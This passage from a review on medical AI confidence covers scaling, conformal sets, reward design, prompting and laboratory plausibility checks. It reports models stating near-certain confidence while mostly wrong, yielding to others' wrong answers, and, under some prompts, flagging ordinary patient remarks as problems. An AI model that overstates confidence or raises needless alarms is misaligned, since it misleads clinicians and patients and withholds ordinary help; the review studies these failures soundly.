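Platt scaling normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, as relabelling did in the worked example of 100 answers. In Byun and colleagues' tests, AUROC was the same to three decimals before and after scaling. When questions have several options, temperature scaling can change the order of a few of them, because the new top probability also depends on how the remaining probability was spread across the other options. However, it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

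*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case from testing MedGemma-27B on images of bowel tissue. The model stated a confidence between 90% and 100% nearly every time but was right about 40% of the time. The search for the best T reached its limit of 200, which moves nearly every confidence to about 50%. ECE fell from 0.553 to 0.106, which is roughly the gap between 50% confidence and 40% accuracy. Reporting only the two ECE figures would make this look like a great success, even though nearly every answer now has about the same confidence.

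Improving the ranking requires a second signal. Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether each answer depended on the image, which raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eight models. The gain was larger on open-ended questions (7.3 points), but on closed questions one model's stated confidence ranked answers slightly worse than before. For text, Halevy and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without the patient's details provides the same kind of signal.

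Another candidate is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on textbook-style medical questions and tests them on three other styles of writing. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095, with the largest drop on text written like clinical notes, the style a probe would need to handle in a hospital.

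### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version works as follows:

1. Take m questions with known answers, and for each compute s = 1 − (the model's probability for the right option).
2. Sort these values from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the one in position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
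3. For a new question, include every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 known questions, q is the 90th smallest value of s. If q is 0.93, every option with a probability of at least 7% goes into the set, so four options at 62.5%, 25%, 10% and 2.5% give a set of three. The guarantee holds because, if the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its value of s is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true however bad the model is, but a bad model will produce large sets.

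In Mariya's results, coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, but the sets were large. At 90% coverage, the sets from rescaled probabilities held on average 63% of the options for Qwen in English, 78% for Qwen in Arabic, and 86% and 89% for Jais. Sets of randomly picked options would need to hold 90% of them to reach the same coverage. For a quarter of the English questions, Qwen's set contained every option, so a doctor would learn only that the model couldn't rule any of them out.

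The 90% guarantee also holds only on average across all questions, so coverage can be lower for some groups of them. Qwen gave a single option for 23% of English questions, and that option was right 86.7% of the time. Coverage was only 78% on the 128 Arabic surgery questions. That shortfall is unlikely to be chance, so a surgeon asking such questions would get less than the stated coverage.

### When the cases change

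Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that new cases resemble the ones used for fitting. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) deliberately violates this assumption by fitting the temperature T on one collection of chest X-rays and applying it to another. ECE improved only slightly, if at all, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of model and disease. The fitted T was below 1, which raises confidence in every prediction, including the wrong ones.

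Conformal prediction can fail more severely. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* reports a 2026 evaluation of conventional models that predict kidney disease. When the patients came from a different population, coverage fell to 22–25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, and that answer was wrong about three quarters of the time. A hospital that tracked coverage would notice this drop only after learning the patients' true diagnoses.

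The text around a question can have a similar effect. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when a language model first read unanimous wrong answers from other models, although the questions were unchanged. A patient's remark that a glucose of 800 is "under control" might have the same effect, though the study didn't test this.

This is a serious limit for implausible values. Developers fit these corrections on questions whose numbers are right, so a message with a mistyped temperature is unlike the questions used to fit them. A T chosen on exam questions would apply the same correction to the woman's 48°C as to 39.2°C.

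### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can change the ranking as well as the scale, because the model can learn what its errors look like. *Just how sure are you?* describes a method from the Polytechnic University of Milan for questions about medical images. For each training question, the researchers made four versions by keeping the image or replacing it with a black one, and by keeping the wrong options or swapping them for others. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. The training then minimised

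λ × Brier + (1 − λ) × anchor + α × alignment + β × preservation.

The Brier term pulls the model's confidence towards the target, while the anchor pulls it towards 50% to keep it from drifting to the extremes. Alignment requires confidence to change between versions by as much as accuracy does, so if removing the image halves the model's accuracy, its confidence should fall to match. Preservation keeps the model's answers close to what they were.

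| Test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (same source as the training questions) | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

These figures are for MedGemma-4B. The AUROC of 0.926 was measured on questions from the same source as the training set. Most of the gain in AUROC disappeared on the second test set, and nearly all of it disappeared on the hardest one.

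ECE got slightly worse on the first set, and the anchor may be part of the reason. With the Brier and anchor terms alone, the best confidence for an answer with true chance p is λp + (1 − λ)/2. The researchers set λ to 0.7 in one version of the method, which would lower a justified confidence of 95% to 81.5%. The anchor therefore encourages some underconfidence on easy questions, which seems acceptable in exchange for fewer confident errors.

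The alignment term is the most interesting part for clinical values because it trains the model's confidence to depend on the evidence. A developer could use a deleted or corrupted laboratory result in place of the black image, and train the model to be less confident when a result is missing or makes no sense. The Milan team worked only with images and answer options, so we don't yet know whether this would work.

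### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many answers and strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Wang and colleagues study a reward for an answer with outcome z (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and stated confidence c:

R = z − (c − z)².

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (c − p)².

As with the Brier score, the best policy is to state c = p. The z at the front prevents a model from getting a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. It makes the expected score p² when c = p, so answers more likely to be correct have higher expected scores.

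*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains confidence with a logarithmic score instead of a squared one, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence is penalized about 4.6 under the logarithmic rule, compared with 0.7 at 50% confidence. The squared penalties are 0.98 and 0.25. The heavier penalty may be justified in medicine, because patients are most likely to act on a wrong answer when it is stated firmly.

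Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the squared reward. On other mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.145 and AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82. The gains were smaller on general questions outside mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.312 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

They trace the remaining error to the model's tendency to state high confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that almost never writes "40%" has little chance to learn when 40% is right. After training, the model still relied on a few high values. Its accuracy differed by 39 points between an easier and a harder set of problems, but its average confidence differed by only about 10.

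Their remedy is a round of ordinary training beforehand, with equal numbers of examples for each level of confidence. They sample 50 answers to a question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. Adding this step lowered ECE further, to 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 elsewhere, with no loss of accuracy. None of the test sets was medical, and the weaker results outside mathematics suggest that a hospital couldn't use a model trained this way as is.

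### Prompting for better confidence

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training, but it improves calibration less. Byun and colleagues tried more than eight ways of obtaining confidence on medical images, including step-by-step reasoning and warnings about penalties for errors. None improved calibration consistently. The main exception among the stated-confidence prompts was the "top-K" family, in which the model gives several candidate answers with a confidence for each. The best of these lowered ECE on open-ended questions only to 0.356, compared with 0.042 for Platt scaling. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

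*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports more favourable results for prompting. Its method cut the average ECE of LLaVA-1.5-med-7B from 0.443 to 0.262 and raised AUROC from 0.49 to 0.55. These are real improvements, but the model still isn't fit to guide a clinician, because its confidence is off by 26 points on average and ranks its answers barely better than chance.

### Instructing a model to question the patient

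Prompts can also target the input. Li and colleagues tried four on the 692 difficult dialogues in CPB-Bench:

- **Step-by-step reasoning:** the model reasons before it writes the doctor's reply.
- **Direct instruction:** the prompt describes the kinds of patient behaviour that CPB-Bench covers, such as self-diagnosis, and how to respond to each.
- **Assessment:** the model first analyses the patient's latest message for errors and inconsistencies, then replies.
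- **Self-review:** the model drafts a reply, checks the draft for safety problems and revises it.

They ran the same prompts on 352 normal dialogues and counted false alarms, meaning replies that treated ordinary remarks as a problem. Each cell shows the number of failures on the 692 difficult dialogues, followed by the number of false alarms on the 352 normal ones.

| Model | No added prompt | Step by step | Direct instruction | Assessment | Self-review |
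|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 / 3 | 40 / 7 | 1 / 45 | 8 / 22 | 28 / 10 |
| GPT-5 | 3 / 1 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 6 | 11 / 8 | 6 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 5 / 23 | 8 / 17 | 13 / 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 / 2 | 15 / 4 | 3 / 25 | 6 / 15 | 11 / 22 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 10 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 2 / 58 | 7 / 39 | 12 / 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 / 4 | 74 / 16 | 29 / 141 | 25 / 114 | 38 / 31 |

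In all eleven models that Li and colleagues tested, direct instruction reduced failures but increased false alarms. Step-by-step reasoning made eight of the models worse on the difficult dialogues. This is surprising, since Qwen3-32B had done much better on the 50 abnormal values with its built-in reasoning turned on. In the main collection, though, Qwen failed 12 times both with and without built-in reasoning.

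Whether direct instruction is worthwhile depends on how common the difficult messages are. If they make up one message in ten, the instruction would prevent about 4 GPT-4 failures in 1,000 messages and cause about 107 false alarms, or roughly 26 for each failure avoided. For GPT-5 the ratio is about 44 to 1, though it is based on a difference of only two failures. An unnecessary question about a potassium result takes a few seconds, while missing a dangerous result could be fatal, so 26 to 1 might be acceptable for dangerous values but would be hard to defend for a patient's remarks about a cold.

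The counts are inexact because GPT-4o graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human reviewers 77.89% of the time on the sample they checked. That sample included every reply GPT-4o had flagged as a failure, so this rate doesn't apply equally to all replies, but it is low enough to make a change from three failures to one meaningless. The check covered failures but not false alarms.

Li and colleagues didn't run the four prompts on their 50 abnormal values, and none of the prompts mentions clinical measurements. The one-line warning made GPT-5 far less likely to accept invented tests and diseases, so an instruction about numerical values might also work. Tests of such an instruction should include normal values to check whether the model wrongly flags them as abnormal.

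### Letting code decide

A developer can also limit the model to reading clinical notes and leave the decision to ordinary code. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built such a system for six clinical scores, including the HEART score for chest pain. The language model marks each fact as present, absent or unknown and supplies an exact quote from the note. The code discards any claim whose quote isn't in the note, converts the units, rejects implausible values and works out which scores are still possible.

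The HEART score is the sum of points from five items. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. The troponin result contributes 0 to 2 points. If the other items add up to 2, the total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the system requests the troponin result to determine whether the risk is low or moderate. If they add up to 0, the system doesn't request it, because the total can't exceed 2 and the risk is low either way.

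Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician in Chile, tested this on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the reader, and a program played the clinician who answers the questions. In the "unreliable" condition, the clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions and got 5% wrong.

| Method | Right category | Questions per case | Under-triage | Right category, unreliable clinician | Under-triage, unreliable clinician |
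|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Ask for everything missing | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 decides for itself | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% | 88.0% | 8.4% |

Treating a missing fact as normal put about one patient in twelve into too low a risk category. Yet this method had the highest accuracy in the table with the unreliable clinician, because it rarely asked anything and so rarely had to abstain, and the test counted abstaining as an error.

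Code has fewer advantages over a strong model. Opus 5.5 did as well as the code with the reliable clinician, and on messier notes it beat the system that used Haiku as its reader (99.8% against 98.6%). But about 10% of Opus's questions couldn't have changed the category, and with the unreliable clinician it sometimes answered before the category was settled, which the code never did.

The synthetic notes were also easier than real ones, and one Claude model wrote them for another to read. Of 584 real case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for HEART only 13% did.

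This design would prompt a request for the drowsy woman's missing potassium result, regardless of the model's confidence that it would be normal, because the result could change her treatment. The design works only where someone has already written down the rule, and most medical questions have no such rule.

False values are harder to catch than missing ones because the quote check confirms only that a number appears in the note, not that it is true. A false value stated in the note, such as "It's eight hundred," would pass.

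### Range, unit and change checks

Hospital laboratories have long used automatic rules to catch doubtful results before a doctor sees them. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* describes the main tools: limits on the value itself, limits on the change since the patient's last result, and limits predicted from a related test. A chatbot or a record system could apply the same rules to the numbers it receives.

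| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A temperature of 48°C | 38°C written for a true 40°C |
| Unit | A glucose of 5.5 labelled mg/dL | A number that is possible in both units |
| Change from the last result | A blood sample from the wrong patient | Any error in a first result |
| Consistency with a related test | A haemoglobin of 4.1 typed for 14.1 | An error that affects both tests |

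The unit check can fail dangerously. A glucose of 30 with no unit could be 30 mg/dL, which is far too low and needs sugar at once, or 30 mmol/L, which is about 540 mg/dL and may need insulin. The code can list both interpretations, but someone has to ask which unit was used, because a wrong guess could kill the patient. Even in a structured record, the fixed rules in Ghafouri's test missed most of the wrong units.

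A change check needs a limit for each test. Laboratories often use the reference change value, which combines the analyser's own variation (CV_a) with the normal variation within one person (CV_i):

limit = √2 × z × √(CV_a² + CV_i²),

where z is 2.58 if only 1% of harmless changes should exceed the limit. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* arrives at 8.5% for HbA1c, the measure of average blood sugar. A rise from 7.0 to 7.5 is a change of 7.1% and passes, while a rise from 5.5 to 6.0 is 9.1% and goes to a person for review.

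These checks suit stable measurements. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, gives the average volume of red blood cells as a good example, because it hardly varies from day to day. Glucose can double after a meal, so a limit loose enough to tolerate that would miss most errors. The recommendations also note that a large difference may reflect a real change in the patient or a problem with the sample, and the check doesn't show which.

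A consistency check can find errors in values that are not extreme. Haemoglobin in g/dL is usually about a third of the haematocrit, the percentage of blood made up of red cells. A haemoglobin of 4.1 is possible in a very ill patient, but next to a haematocrit of 42% it is almost certainly a typing error. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* adds nine rules of this kind to a laboratory system to catch sampling faults and drug interference that don't produce extreme results.

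Every rule has to balance missed errors against false alarms. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, a laboratory first set its limits for blood salts somewhat wider than the reference intervals. Small faults, such as unstable voltage, shifted a few results without breaking any rule, and staff found these errors only by checking manually. The laboratory then narrowed the limits to the reference intervals, which by definition exclude about 5% of healthy people's results on each test, so those results will now need a manual check.

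One version of the HbA1c system held back about 16% of results. A laboratory has staff to review them, but a chatbot that questioned one reading in six would soon annoy its users.

For critical results, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, also from Croatia, instead advises that a person should validate the result and report it to the clinician immediately. A laboratory can therefore act on a number immediately while still doubting it, as a good reply to the patient's glucose of 800 would.

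### What people do with a displayed confidence

Well-calibrated confidence helps only if it leads people to rely on right answers and check wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or uncertain words shaded in red.

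Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the model, and the step-by-step display also made them search the web and open links less. No display reliably improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too hard. Poor scores may also explain the result, because the researchers didn't select the scores for quality and note that such scores are often overconfident. If the scores barely distinguish wrong answers from right ones, a display can't direct attention to the wrong ones.

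Other experiments had mixed results on whether showing confidence helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the system's confidence followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), on breast cancer, found that low displayed confidence reduced agreement with the system and made people take longer over the diagnosis, which is the intended effect, but high displayed confidence slightly lowered their performance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of general question answering, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the system's answer.

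Doctors may respond more to evidence than to percentages. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the model's wrong answer seemed well supported. Those who saw no support for the model's answer in the sources kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. This doesn't prove that the sources changed their minds. A physician already inclined to switch may have read the source more generously, even though the instructions were to judge it separately from the answer. Still, the gap is large enough to raise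 doubts about citations as a safeguard.

General warnings seem to do little to help people decide when to rely on a model. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of 500 people, explanations of the risks of health chatbots lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. People's confidence that they knew when to use such a chatbot stayed high, at 3.85 with the explanations and 3.97 without them.

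Some people also misunderstand what a confidence figure means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked" the answer, and several changed their interpretation during the conversation. A patient who reads "95% confident" beside advice about a blood sugar reading might assume that the reading has been checked, when the model has only taken it as given.
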